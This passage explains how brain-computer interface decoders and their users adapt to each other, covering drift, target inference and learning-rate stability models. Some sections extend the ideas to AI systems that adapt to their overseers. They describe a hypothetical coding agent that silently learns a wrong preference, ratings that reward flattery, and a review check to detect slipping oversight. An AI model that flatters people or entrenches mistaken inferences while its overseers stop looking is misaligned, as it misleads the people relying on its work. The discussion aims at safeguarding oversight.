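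T5, a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury and 192 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex, tested the method for 28 days. In each session he alternated between three decoders: one that the algorithm kept refitting, one with fixed weights, and one that used Degenhart and colleagues' method to align each day's neural activity with the first day's. None of them received the true targets for training after the first day. All three corrected for constant bias, so even the decoder with fixed weights was not completely fixed.

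The refitted decoder gave T5 the fastest control throughout, and its advantage was largest when his neural activity differed most from the first day's. Alignment was erratic and often no better than the fixed decoder. Drift does not always get steadily worse, and an old decoder can become useful again. With the fixed decoder, T5 needed an average of 6.8 seconds per target on day 14, in trials capped at ten seconds, but 3.6 seconds by day 28, apparently because his neural activity had moved back towards its original pattern.

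This result came from one man doing a simple task, moving to one target after another. The version of alignment he used also linked every day to the first day, which puts it at a disadvantage when changes build up. Wilson and colleagues tested a version that links each day to the day before, but only in simulation. They simulated a user whose neural tuning drifted for 60 days, then measured the average time to reach a target.

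| Method | Seconds per target on day 60 |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights, with speed retuned daily | 9.6 |
| Alignment to the first day | 8.6 |
| Target inference from the first day's decoder | 7.9 |
| Alignment from each day to the next | about twice the time with known targets |
| Daily refitting with known targets | 1.5 |
| Daily refitting with inferred targets | 1.5 |

Target inference therefore works only if the machine also updates often, while the difference from the day before is still small. When updated daily, the simulated machine did about as well with inferred targets as with known ones. The simulation assumed fairly regular drift, which real brains may not show.

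Speech interfaces need frequent recalibration too, but it is harder to infer what their users intended. Khajehnejad and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2026, report that performance can still fall over time and that systems can need substantial retraining. A cursor's movement gives some indication of where the user wants to go, but attempted speech has no visible beginning or end, so the decoder has to work out where each sound or word starts as well as what it is. Many systems also use a language model to turn uncertain output into likely sentences. The reviewers warn that the language model can come to outweigh the neural evidence, and they suggest treating training labels as design choices rather than as the truth. A system retrained on the sentences its language model produced might learn to associate a person's brain activity with fluent sentences the person never meant.

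### When a wrong guess becomes training data

The main objection to a machine that follows its user is that it can train on its own errors. Suppose T5 wants the left of two neighbouring buttons, but the decoder has drifted and the cursor lands on the right one. The machine infers that he wanted the right button and labels his neural activity as an attempt to move right. The refitted decoder is then slightly more likely to send the cursor right the next time he wants to go left. A fixed decoder would also have made the first mistake, but that mistake would not have made later ones more likely.

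Gilja and colleagues raise this problem about an earlier experiment in which a decoder retrained itself on its own output, with no information about the task. Over 29 days, the method slowed the decline in one monkey's performance but never raised it above its starting level. They suggest that errors in the first fit may have carried over into each later one. Wilson and colleagues cite the same experiment as encouraging, since the monkey kept control of the cursor for a month. Both readings seem fair, because a method can keep a decoder working without being able to improve it.

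The best reply to the objection is that the user can see the mistake and correct it. If the cursor veers right, T5 pushes left until it reaches the button he wants, and the machine can then infer his target from where the cursor ended up. Wilson and colleagues tested this in simulation. They let alignment errors build up until the decoder was at least 70 degrees away from the user's actual tuning, then switched to target inference. More alignment could not remove the existing error, however much data it used, but target inference reduced it to far below where it had started. On recorded data, where nobody could steer, target inference failed when the tuning had changed a great deal. The method works only if the user still has enough control to reach the target eventually.

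Engineers can also make the machine more cautious, in at least three ways.

One safeguard is to rely less on doubtful guesses, by ignoring those below a confidence threshold or giving them less weight. In T5's recordings, weighting worked better than a strict cutoff or treating every moment equally. But in recordings from a second man, T11, who was writing emails and browsing the web, weighting made the decoder worse. An algorithm's confidence is reliable only if its model of the user is accurate, and a person reading a web page may leave the cursor somewhere for reasons unrelated to a target. Wilson and colleagues advise checking for each user whether weighting helps.

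Another is to make small updates, as in the blending formula. This protects against an occasional bad batch but not against a consistent misreading, where it mainly gives someone more time to notice the error. If every batch suggests −4, a decoder with α = 0.25 falls from 4 to 2, then to 0.5, and goes negative on the third update.

The third is to keep something from a period when the user's intentions were known. Alignment to a reference day does this most directly, since the original decoder never changes. Wilson and colleagues did it to a lesser degree with T5 by rescaling each refitted decoder to match the overall strength of the first day's. In 239 pairs of T5's past sessions, they also averaged the outputs of an aligned decoder and a decoder refitted to inferred targets. The average reached 96 per cent of the score of a decoder trained on known targets, while each method alone reached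 about 90 per cent. The average probably did better because the two methods make different mistakes, since one depends on the old signals and the other on the new movements. But a reference also goes out of date, sometimes quickly, as T5's results show.

### AI systems that fit themselves to their overseers

Some AI systems already adapt to people in a similar way. They collect ratings, edits or approvals, infer what the person prefers, and adjust their behaviour to match. The code editor Cursor is a well-documented case. In September 2025 its developer described training its autocomplete model by rewarding it for suggestions that programmers accepted and penalising it for those they rejected. The company released updated versions to users throughout the day.

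Inferring what a programmer wanted from an accepted suggestion is a guess, much like inferring the target a person meant to reach with a brain-computer interface. A programmer may accept a suggestion because it is right, or because it is nearly right and quicker to fix than to type out. Training only on acceptances treats the two cases alike. Ratings have a related problem, since people may reward a system for flattering them. Cursor's model also learns from all its users together, whereas a decoder follows one person. If most programmers like short suggestions, the tool will become less suited to a programmer who prefers long ones.

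The agents that learn from a user's edits over many sessions, which Moghaddam and Alipour mention in their review, are closer to a personal decoder. Suppose the programmer from the earlier sections deletes a comment from the agent's code, perhaps because it was wrong or repeated what the code already made clear. The agent stores a note that the programmer dislikes comments and stops writing them. The programmer is too busy to notice, and the agent treats the lack of complaints as confirmation.

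T5 would have caught a mistake like this because a cursor going the wrong way is obvious and he had a reason to correct it at once, whereas the programmer would have to notice something missing. If the simulations are a guide, a machine can recover from bad guesses only while its user keeps correcting them. Self-adjusting AI systems would then be safest where errors are easy to see and riskiest where an overseer has stopped looking. This is an inference from cursor control, and none of the interface studies tested it on AI systems.

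The same precautions have fairly direct equivalents for a coding agent. The agent could ask the programmer before storing a preference inferred from a single edit, and it could require several similar edits before changing its behaviour much. It could also show the programmer its stored notes, so the programmer could correct wrong guesses. The developer could keep a set of past tasks that the programmer has checked carefully and run each updated agent on them. That set would need renewing too, because a programmer who didn't want comments on one project may want them on the next.

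## The case for letting both adapt at a planned pace

Users of a fixed decoder can have poor control for days at first. An adaptive decoder avoids this, but it still depends on the activity the user produces. Madduri and colleagues cite a study of 168 beginners who used an adaptive interface that read their brain activity through the scalp. Of these, 22 per cent could not control it efficiently, possibly because they could not vary the signal features the decoder read.

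Engineers who want both sides to adapt give each the job it does better. The machine corrects poor initial settings and compensates for changes in the signal, while the person builds up skill, which takes longer but lasts. The difficulty is timing, because a machine that changes too often keeps altering what the person is trying to learn.

### Occasional updates

Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues (2014), in *Closed-loop decoder adaptation shapes neural plasticity for skillful neuroprosthetic control*, had two monkeys practise moving a cursor in series of several consecutive days. At the start of each series, the researchers adapted the decoder while the monkey used it. They deliberately adapted it more in some series than in others, so one monkey's initial success rate ranged from 21 to 86 per cent across series. After that, they left the decoder alone unless performance fell from one day to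 the next or a neuron the decoder relied on vanished from the recording. In those cases they adapted it again for three to five minutes, enough for one or two updates, and these changes were much smaller than the first ones.

The monkeys kept improving, and their neural activity still settled into a stable pattern. They retained the skill from day to day and through a change in the task. Ganguly and Carmena had found no stable pattern when they refitted the decoder every day, so the size and frequency of decoder changes probably matter more than whether the decoder changes at all.

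The updates also affected what the monkeys learned. A later analysis, *Assistive sensory-motor perturbations influence learned neural representations*, found that when the decoder adapted, information about the task became concentrated in fewer neurons. This did not happen with fixed decoders. The skill could therefore suffer more if one of those neurons drops out of the recording.

Silversmith, Abiri and colleagues (2021), in *Plug-and-play control of a brain-computer interface through neural map stabilization*, tested two schedules for adapting the decoder with one paralysed participant, who had 128 electrodes on the surface of the brain. When the engineers started the decoder afresh each day, performance got worse and the participant relearned control at a varying pace. They also tried carrying the decoder's weights over from session to session and letting it keep adapting. With this schedule,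 the participant's neural activity consolidated, and eventually the interface worked without recalibration. The participant could then learn to add a mouse click without losing any control of the cursor.

Karunesh Ganguly, who ran the earlier monkey experiment, was also this study's senior author. In Neuroscience News' *First ‘Plug and Play’ Brain Prosthesis Demoed in Paralyzed Person*, he compares daily resets to making someone learn to ride a bicycle from scratch over and over.

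The result was partly due to the implant's unusually stable signals. *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics*, a review that treats drift as inevitable, concludes that everyday use will require continuous recalibration. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because an update that only compensates for drift gives the user little new to learn.

### Training for a race

*The Cybathlon BCI race* (Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researchers trained two men with tetraplegia for a public competition in 2016. Each contestant, or pilot, used brain activity recorded through the scalp to control a figure running along a virtual track. Coloured stretches of track required one of three commands, and white stretches required none. The right command sped the figure up and a wrong one slowed it down. A perfect run took 54 seconds, and a run with no commands would take 162.

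The older pilot, P1, was 48 and had 35 training sessions between April and October. The younger, P2, was 30 and had 16 between July and October. They practised mostly at home, about twice a week. The system distinguished imagined or attempted movements of both hands from those of both feet. The engineers trained a candidate decoder on the new data after every session but discarded most candidates because they were no better than the decoder in use. They replaced the working decoder only twice for each pilot.

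| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average race time, first four racing sessions | 139 s | 146 s |
| Average race time, last four | 117 s | 118 s |
| Correct commands, first four | 54% | 82% |
| Correct commands, last four | 94% | 97% |
| Time in the qualifying race | 90 s | 123 s |
| Time in the final | 190 s | 125 s |

P2 won the final. P1 had set the competition record that morning, then finished last of four in the afternoon, slower than if he had sent no commands. The brain pattern that normally accompanied his imagined hand movements had disappeared, so he couldn't send any command that depended on it.

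Race times could have improved because the engineers found better decoders, even if the pilots learned nothing. So Perdikis and colleagues also calculated, for each practice run or race, how far apart the brain signals for hands and feet were, relative to how much each varied. This measure does not depend on the decoder's weights. It rose gradually in both men and kept rising after the engineers last replaced the decoder. There was no sudden jump, which would have suggested that a pilot had found a better mental trick.

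Some of P1's improvement came from a change to the game controls. He had two reliable mental commands but needed a third for sliding, and at first the figure slid whenever he had been inactive for a set time. Following his suggestions, the engineers made two different commands in quick succession trigger the slide instead. His median time on the sliding stretches fell from 12.4 seconds to 5.1. His brain signals also became easier to tell apart while he used the new controls, which had not happened with the old ones, perhaps because clearer signals now helped him more in the game.

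Perdikis and colleagues argue that their field has neglected the human learner. Early interfaces used simple decoders and relied on long user training. Then machine learning improved, and more than half of published work focused on signal processing and algorithms. Studies that claim mutual learning mostly report that accuracy went up, and few follow disabled users for long or check whether the users' brain signals changed. De Santis (2021) makes a similar complaint in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, citing among others a 2020 article by Perdikis and José del R. Millán, another member of the Cybathlon team.

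Perdikis and colleagues propose recalibrating rarely and accepting some short-term loss of accuracy so that the user has something steady to learn. The engineers replaced the decoder only twice in several months, but they kept checking whether a new one would help. Apart from that checking, this comes close to the case for a fixed machine.

### Who leads

When both sides adapt, one of them can lead. Madduri and colleagues describe the leader as the side that makes a change, then waits while the other responds, perhaps many times, before changing again. In most adaptive brain-computer interfaces, the user leads and the decoder follows. Merel, Pianto and colleagues go to the other extreme with a pre-computed decoder, which is set once in anticipation of how the user will respond and leaves all later adaptation to the user.

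De Santis works out what following could look like when the machine has no idea what the user wants. The model is of a body-machine interface, in which sensors on the arms produce eight numbers, q, and the interface turns them into two cursor coordinates, p:

p = Bq

With eight inputs and only two outputs, many arm movements leave the cursor where it is. De Santis measures efficiency as the share of the movement that reaches the cursor:

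r = ‖p‖² / ‖q‖²

Suppose a movement has a component of size 3 in directions the interface reads and a component of size 4 in directions it doesn't read. Then r = 9/25, or 0.36, so nearly two-thirds of the movement is wasted by this measure. The simulated user repeats movements with a high r more often. Meanwhile, the interface rotates B towards the directions in which the user moves most. It does this without information about the target on the screen, which was the main thing the decoders in the previous section had to be given or estimate.

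De Santis simulated 400 combinations of learning rates for the user and the interface. When the two rates were equal, the directions the user favoured and the directions the interface read ended up less than one degree apart on average. With a fixed interface and realistic movements, the gap stayed at 40 degrees or more. Pairing an interface that learns fast with a user who learns slowly was unstable. The simulated users still had to learn when the interface adapted, and they generally changed their movements more than they did with a fixed interface.

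Efficiency can be high even when the user doesn't get what they want. De Santis had to add constraints to the simulation because a user rewarded only for efficiency could move along a single line or hardly move at all. Real users have tasks to do, which should prevent this.

*Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* (De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi, 2020) had already reported a test of this kind of interface on 20 volunteers without disabilities. Ten used a fixed mapping and ten used one that adapted to their movements during 18 minutes of reaching for targets. Both groups learned to reach faster. The group with the adaptive mapping wasted less movement, and the adaptation did not impair their ability to follow a moving target, which they had not practised.

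An interface that adapts to the user's habits can hinder rehabilitation. If a person with a strong right arm and a weak left one moves the right arm more, the interface gives that arm more control, and the left arm gets less practice. De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi suggest that a rehabilitation interface should instead draw the user away from established habits and towards the movements they need to recover. Emily Oby and colleagues similarly guided monkeys to produce new neural patterns by gradually changing the decoder towards a mapping that was too hard for them at first.

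Madduri and colleagues suggest that the decoder could first follow a new user, who needs early success to stay interested, and later begin to lead the user towards a better strategy. For the decoder to lead, the engineer must know which strategy is better. Choosing a fixed decoder in advance was hard because it required the same knowledge.

### A staged schedule

These studies suggest a schedule with three stages. It is a synthesis, and none of them tested the whole of it.

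The machine adapts quickly at first, because the user has little skill to disrupt and learns little from bad control. Under the blending formula from the previous section, the share of the original decoder that remains after n updates with learning rate α is (1 − α)ⁿ. If α is 0.25 and the machine updates every two minutes, only 10 per cent remains after 16 minutes.

Once the user can reach most targets, the decoder adapts more slowly. It keeps its settings from one day to the next and makes small corrections when performance drops. If each weekly update replaces 5% of the decoder (α = 0.05), about two-thirds of the original remains after eight weeks, and the user has had time to adjust to each change.

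Later, updates become rare. The engineers can keep training candidate decoders in the background, as Perdikis and colleagues did, but they install one only if the signal has changed or the candidate is clearly better. A user who has relied on a decoder for months has more to lose from a replacement, so the improvement should be large enough to justify the relearning.

Some evidence supports slowing down. Madduri and colleagues cite an experiment with body movements in which users struggled to control an interface that adapted rapidly. But the right speeds depend on how fast each user learns, which engineers seldom know. Researchers at the University of Washington have begun to calculate which rates let the user and the interface settle, but current practice relies mostly on rules of thumb. Perdikis and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations are partly speculative.

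The schedule works less well if a signal drifts as fast as T5's did, because an engineer who waits for performance to drop may leave the user with a nearly useless cursor. Frequent small updates would then be better even for an expert, provided the user's intentions still move the cursor the same way as before.

### Did both of them learn?

If a person and a machine both change and the cursor improves, the improvement may come entirely from one of them. Perdikis and colleagues had seen hints of this in their earlier study of people spelling words with an adaptive interface, where the users' brain signals became harder to tell apart in the short term. The four main studies in this section deal with the problem in different ways.

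| Study | Comparison | Evidence about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Orsborn and colleagues | The same two monkeys early and late in practice, after different amounts of initial decoder adaptation | Neural activity settled and the skill lasted across days |
| Silversmith and colleagues | One participant, with a decoder that carried over and with one that restarted daily | Neural activity consolidated when the decoder carried over |
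| Perdikis and colleagues | No control group | Brain signals became more distinct, even after the last decoder change |
| De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi | Ten people with an adaptive mapping and ten with a fixed one | Arm sensors recorded how movements changed |

All four papers have evidence that the users adapted as well as the machine. They offer less evidence that a planned pace works best. Silversmith and colleagues made the most relevant comparison, but with only one person. De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi used separate groups, but their whole protocol lasted about an hour.

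Perdikis and colleagues propose treating their competitors as a control group. They sent a questionnaire to the ten other teams, and none of the six that replied had put much effort into the user's learning. This is weak evidence because the teams had different pilots as well as different methods. Competition results are also a noisy way to compare training programmes, since the same man came first in the morning and last in the afternoon.

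A cleaner test would be to give a trained user the decoder from their first day again. If they do better with it than they did that day, they have learned something that does not depend on the later updates. The test works only if the signal has stayed fairly stable, since otherwise the old decoder may fail for reasons unrelated to skill.

### People and AI systems that correct each other

Robotics researchers have also tried to plan how a person and a robot adapt to each other. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in shared autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) designed a robot that steers a person towards a better strategy if the person seems willing to change, and otherwise goes along with what the person prefers. The robot gives way to keep the person's trust. Citing this work, Mannan and Krishnaswamy (2025) write in *Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing*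 that people may stop trusting a system that overrides them too often, even if it improves their results.

Mannan and Krishnaswamy built a system in which a person and an AI model take turns to teach each other. The task is to keep a simulated pendulum upright with a joystick. The pendulum accelerates away from upright according to

θ″ = 600 sin θ

where θ is its angle in degrees and θ″ is its acceleration in degrees per second squared. At 12 degrees it accelerates at about 125 degrees per second squared, and at 60 degrees it counts as crashed. The screen shows the pendulum as a field of dots, half of which jump at random. The person can tell how fast the pendulum is moving but not how far it has tipped, much as a disoriented pilot loses track of which way is up.

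The person first balances the pendulum alone, then with an AI assistant. The assistant shows an arrow when it predicts at least an 80 per cent chance of a crash and the pendulum is more than 12 degrees from upright. Then they swap roles. The AI first balances alone, and on a second run the person corrects it with the joystick. The system records every episode in which the two disagreed about direction, then retrains the AI on that run in about 30 seconds. The AI tries again, and the person decides whether it needs another round.

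Mannan and Krishnaswamy present this as a demonstration, with sample plots but no trial results, so it does not show that the pair does better than either alone. Taking turns makes it possible to measure each side before and after its lesson. But the person is deliberately disoriented while correcting the AI, and some of the corrections are probably wrong. The person also judges when the AI is good enough. An overseer who misunderstands a task could teach an AI the same misunderstanding and then approve the result.

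The programmer and the coding agent could follow a staged schedule. In the first few weeks, the agent picks up the programmer's conventions quickly and asks about anything unclear. After that, its notes and underlying model stay mostly the same, so that the programmer can learn where it goes wrong. Replacements come on announced dates, with a list of changes and a period of closer checking. This schedule is an extrapolation from cursors and body sensors, and no study here tested it on people who oversee AI.

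The programmer's approval rate, which rose from 80 to 95 per cent between March and June in the earlier example, would still be ambiguous. But because AI outputs are easy to store, the programmer's team could set aside some of the agent's March changes that the programmer never saw and mix them, unlabelled, into the June reviews. If the programmer approves about 80 per cent of them, the agent's work has probably improved; if 95 per cent, the standard of review has probably slipped.

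## When two learners settle and when they do not

Amy Orsborn, Sam Burden and their team at the University of Washington treat the user and the decoder as two players in a game to calculate which learning rates let the pair settle. Each player changes its own settings to reduce its own loss.

*Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) describes the model and an experiment that tests it. Even in the simplest version, which has one signal, one target and two adjustable numbers, the two learners can settle, overshoot or drift.

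### One signal and one target

Put the target at 1. The user multiplies it by E to produce a signal, and the decoder multiplies the signal by D, so the cursor lands at DE. Each side pays for the error and also for its own effort:

user's cost = (1 − DE)² + λE²

decoder's cost = (1 − DE)² + λD²

The user's effort is roughly how hard the muscles or neurons work, and the decoder's effort is how strongly it amplifies the signal. λ sets how much effort counts relative to error, and here it is the same for the user and the decoder.

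At every update, each side moves a little way down the slope of its own cost:

E_new = E + 2a [D(1 − DE) − λE]

D_new = D + 2b [E(1 − DE) − λD]

Here a is the user's learning rate and b is the decoder's. Suppose λ is 0.5, both rates are 0.1, and the pair starts at E = 1 and D = 0.5. The user's bracketed term is −0.25, so E falls to 0.95. The decoder's is +0.25, so D rises to 0.55. The user works slightly less hard, the decoder amplifies slightly more, and the cursor moves from 0.50 to 0.52.

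The pair stops changing when both brackets are zero:

D(1 − DE) = λE and E(1 − DE) = λD

Dividing one equation by the other gives D² = E². Opposite signs cannot satisfy both equations, so D = E, and then 1 − D² = λ. The stationary points are therefore D = E = ±√(1 − λ), or ±0.707 when λ is 0.5. The negative pair works as well as the positive one because the user sends an inverted signal and the decoder inverts it back. There is also a useless stationary point at D = E = 0, where the user sends nothing and the decoder ignores its input. If λ is 1 or more, this is the only stationary point, because the penalty on effort outweighs any gain in accuracy.

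A stationary point is only useful if the pair returns to it after a disturbance. Near either of the 0.707 points, one update multiplies a small disturbance in D by 1 − 2b. With b = 0.5, the disturbance disappears after one update. With b = 0.9, the decoder overshoots, and a disturbance of 0.1 becomes −0.08, then 0.064, and keeps shrinking. With b = 1.1, the same disturbance becomes −0.12, then 0.144, and keeps growing. The same holds for the user with a in place of b, so the pair settles if each rate is between 0 and 1. Madduri reports this condition.

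### When both sides correct the same error

In that result, neither side's limit depends on how fast the other learns, which is odd for a theory of two learners. This is because λ was set to 0.5. In general, a disturbance x in the user's setting also shifts the decoder's next setting by −2b(1 − 2λ)x, which is zero at λ = 0.5.

Take λ = 0.1 instead. The pair now rests at D = E = 0.949, with DE = 0.9. If x and y are small disturbances in E and D, one update gives

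x_new = (1 − 2a)x − 1.6a y

y_new = (1 − 2b)y − 1.6b x

Repeated updates stretch or shrink such disturbances by two factors, the eigenvalues of this pair of equations. The disturbances die out if both eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. Here the danger is at −1, where a disturbance changes sign at every update without getting smaller. For rates below 1, both eigenvalues stay above −1 when one plus their sum plus their product is positive. The sum is 2 − 2a − 2b and the product is 1 − 2a − 2b + 1.44ab, so the condition is

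4 − 4(a + b) + 1.44ab > 0

If the user learns slowly, with a = 0.05, the decoder's rate can be as high as about 0.97, but this limit drops to about 0.61 when a = 0.5. Both the user and the decoder respond to the same error, and neither allows for the other's next correction, so together they can overcorrect.

At a = b = 0.6, for example, each side would settle if the other held still, but together they can end up alternating indefinitely, with the cursor covering 63 per cent of the distance to the target after one update and 110 per cent after the next. The decoder can avoid this by taking the user's change into account when it updates. Merel, Fox and colleagues proposed such an update in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*.

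A pair can also fail to settle because the two learners' goals conflict. In Madduri's model, both learners' updates lower the same combined quantity, error² + λE² + λD², so they cannot cycle if their steps are small enough. Learners with opposing goals can cycle, as in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser always has a reason to switch. Chasnov (2024), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, notes that learning algorithms in such settings can cycle without converging, and that the learners' relative speed affects both stability and which equilibrium they reach.

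### What happens without a penalty

The penalty also makes the pair stop short of the target. At λ = 0.5, the cursor covers only half the distance. Setting λ to zero would seem better, because then only error would matter.

Then every pair with DE = 1 is perfect, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1), and nothing holds the pair at any one of them. Suppose D and E are both 1, and tiredness or a shifted electrode raises the user's signal to 1.2. The cursor overshoots. If both sides correct in small equal steps, they end up near D = 0.90 and E = 1.12. The cursor is accurate again, but the pair does not return to (1, 1).

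"Neutral" is a more exact term for the λ = 0 case than "unstable", which Madduri uses. One of the two eigenvalues is exactly 1, so a disturbance along the line of perfect pairs neither grows nor shrinks. Performance stays good while the settings drift. The section on private habits discusses the consequences of having many equally good pairs.

Drift can still cause real instability. Near any perfect pair, one round of updates removes a share of the error equal to

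2aD² + 2bE²

If this share is above 2, the pair overshoots by more than the original error. When both learn at the same rate, that rate must stay below 1/(D² + E²), which is 0.5 at (1, 1) but only about 0.24 at (2, 0.5). A large D amplifies every change in the user's signal, so a correction that was the right size before is now too big. Two learners with rates of 0.3 are stable at (1, 1), so an engineer who tested the interface in its first week would find nothing wrong. The pair becomes unstable once D drifts past about 1.73, even though their rates have not changed.

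The table shows the trade-off for equal learning rates. Its last column shows how much of a small imbalance between D and E remains after ten updates at a rate of 0.05.

| λ | Distance covered to the target | Highest stable rate | Imbalance left after ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.56 | 82% |
| 0 | 100% | 0.5 at (1, 1), lower elsewhere | 100% |

A small penalty reduces accuracy slightly and pulls the two learners weakly back to one place. Real users have some penalty built in because muscle contractions are tiring, but an engineer can set only the decoder's penalty.

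The calculations so far assume that each side learns from the exact slope of its cost. Madduri also simulated learners that estimate the slope by trying small random changes, which is more realistic for a person. All 100 runs approached the predicted stationary points, with learning rates of 0.005 for the user and 0.0025 for the decoder. In a simulation with ten signal channels and λ = 0.25, the cursor reached about 0.75 of the target distance, as the formula predicts.

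### Stalling and falling out of step

Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues (2017), in *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem*, modelled a person and a machine as two linear learners that share one measure of error. In their simulations, the pair easily stalled or got out of sync at some settings, but converged quickly across a broad range of moderate learning rates for the machine. That range depended little on the person.

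They then tested this with people controlling a cursor under a distortion. Performance and ratings were again best when the machine learned at a moderate rate.

The one-dimensional model stalls in its own way when the user starts with a positive setting and the decoder with an equally large negative one. The cursor moves away from the target, so both sides shrink their settings toward zero, where they are useless. Any small imbalance eventually lets the pair escape, but with λ = 0.5 and rates of 0.05, the useful part of the settings grows by only about 5 per cent per update.

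For middling rates, Müller and colleagues' finding that the person matters little is compatible with the limits above, where a faster user lowers the maximum rate for the decoder. At λ = 0.1, a decoder with b = 0.3 settles with any user whose rate is below about 0.78. The user's rate determines whether the two settle mainly when the decoder's rate is already high. This is useful to an engineer who cannot measure how fast a particular person learns.

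### Fourteen people and an adapting decoder

The Washington team published its main experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. According to Gillam, Meta Reality Labs Research and the US National Science Foundation funded the work. Madduri's thesis gives the details. Fourteen volunteers without known motor disorders each wore 64 electrodes on the forearm of their dominant hand, over a muscle that extends the wrist. They tried to keep a cursor on a target that moved unpredictably around a screen. The decoder turned the 64 muscle signals into the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocities, so it had 128 weights to learn.

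Each trial lasted five minutes and began with random weights. About every 20 seconds, the computer calculated the decoder that would have best moved the cursor towards the target during the preceding batch of data, with a penalty on large weights. It then blended this with the current decoder. In terms of the blending formula used earlier, the slow decoder had α = 0.25 and the fast one α = 0.75. (Madduri defines α as the share of the old decoder that remains, so the two numbers appear the other way round in the thesis.)

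The researchers also compared a high penalty with one a tenth as large, and positive starting weights with negative ones. This made eight combinations. Everyone did all eight in random order, took a five-minute break, and did them all again.

Tracking improved within trials, so people could gain control of a randomly set decoder without any calibration. The three settings had different effects.

| Comparison | Improvement in tracking | What changed in the user |
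|---|---|---|
| Fast or slow decoder | Clearly larger with the slow one (p = 0.0001) | The estimated encoder changed more with the slow one |
| High or low penalty | No clear difference (p = 0.33) | Users worked harder under the high penalty |
| Positive or negative starting weights | No clear difference (p = 0.67) | At most a slight difference in the final pairs |

To estimate the encoder, the researchers fitted a linear formula to each 20-second stretch of data. The formula predicted the muscle signals from the target's position and velocity and from the cursor's errors in both. When passed through the decoder, the predicted signals accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the cursor's velocity. The same calculation on muscle data shuffled in time did far worse than guessing the average.

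The researchers could then check whether user and decoder fitted each other. In a perfect fit, the decoder turns the user's response to the target's velocity into cursor movement at exactly that velocity. The product of decoder and encoder is then 1 in each direction, with no leakage from horizontal to vertical, which is the two-dimensional version of DE = 1. Over the five minutes, pairs with the slow decoder approached this ideal, while pairs with the fast one stayed further from it. Madduri suggests that the fast decoder may have changed too quickly for users to match.

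The penalty results show that people and the decoder shared the work, as in the model. A high penalty reduced the decoder's weights, and people only partly made up for this with stronger signals, so the cursor moved more slowly. With the more sensitive decoder, some people relaxed and kept the same cursor speed, others kept up their effort and went faster, and the rest did some of each. The model has no term for cursor speed, so it could not have predicted these differences.

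The starting weights were a weaker test. Under the model, a decoder with negative starting weights should lead users to invert the whole relation between muscle and movement. Users made no such complete inversion, perhaps because they came to the task with habits about which way to move their wrist.

The experiment supports the model less strongly than the close match suggests. In pilot tests of three learning rates, the researchers had found that only the fastest impaired control, so they knew the fast condition was likely to do badly. They also chose penalties they expected not to affect tracking error. The learning-rate result is still a solid finding about people, based on comparisons within each participant. But the model had predicted only that the rate would matter, not at what rate control would suffer.

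### Why the fast decoder did worse

The simplest version of the model suggests that the fast decoder should have settled. For a given user setting E, the decoder's best setting is E/(E² + λ), and one update moves its current setting, D, a fraction 2b(E² + λ) of the way there. At the nonzero stationary points, E² + λ = 1, so this fraction is 2b. Blending in 75 per cent of a new decoder therefore corresponds to b = 0.375, and 25 per cent to b = 0.125.

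Both rates are well inside the stable range. At λ = 0.1, the fast decoder would lose stability only if the user's rate were above about 0.72. A user with a rate of 0.5 already moves all the way to the best response at each update, so a user above 0.72 would be overshooting it by more than 40 per cent. People do overcorrect, so this is possible, but no measurement from the experiment shows that it happened.

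Noise is probably a better explanation. Muscle signals fluctuate, and a decoder fitted to 20 seconds of them partly fits the fluctuations. If the errors in each batch are independent and have the same variance, the long-run variance of the blended decoder is α/(2 − α) times that of a single batch. This ratio is 0.14 for the slow decoder and 0.60 for the fast one, so the standard deviation of the fast decoder's weights would be about twice as large. Madduri likewise suggests that slow adaptation may be less affected by random changes in muscle activity or effort.

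Hsieh and Shanechi (2018), in *Optimizing the learning rate for adaptive estimation of neural encoding models*, worked out this trade-off for two standard kinds of adaptive algorithm. With a higher learning rate, the algorithm converges sooner but has a larger final error. Their method lets an engineer set the largest acceptable error, then calculates the rate that converges fastest within that limit. Its predictions were accurate in simulated interfaces. But Hsieh and Shanechi treat the user's encoding as essentially fixed over the minutes that the decoder takes to learn, on the grounds that it changes over days. Their analysis therefore includes noise but leaves out the second learner, while the one-dimensional model has two learners and no noise in the signal.

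Delay is missing as well. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a learner bases each correction on a result that is one update old. A disturbance then follows

x_new = x − 2b x_previous

and it dies out only if b is below 0.5, half the limit without the delay. Any decoder that learns from batches has some delay, because the user may have changed since the batch began. The model also assumes that each person learns at a constant rate and in step with the decoder, whereas real users learn quickly in one minute, get tired in another, and improve overnight.

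These omissions may also explain why some implanted interfaces work well while adapting very quickly. Madduri points out that people with implants are often experienced users, while the 14 volunteers were new to the task. The best adaptation rate probably depends on the person and the signal quality. A five-minute trial also cannot show whether a fast-adapting decoder would have caught up later.

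On a shorter timescale, a machine can also settle on an estimate of what its user is doing. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes an experiment in which ten people performed a tracking task with a controller that estimated how much each of them cared about staying on target. While people were actively tracking, the estimate rose and levelled off within about 15 seconds. When they were passive, as instructed, it fell quickly. The paper calls these steady states "apparent Nash equilibria". In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing alone. The word "apparent" is sensible because a steady estimate does not prove that the person has stopped adapting.

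### Whether the users really changed

Waggoner objects that the encoder estimated in the *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper can shift even if the user's way of responding stays the same. Changing the decoder changes where the cursor goes, and so changes the situations that the user responds to.

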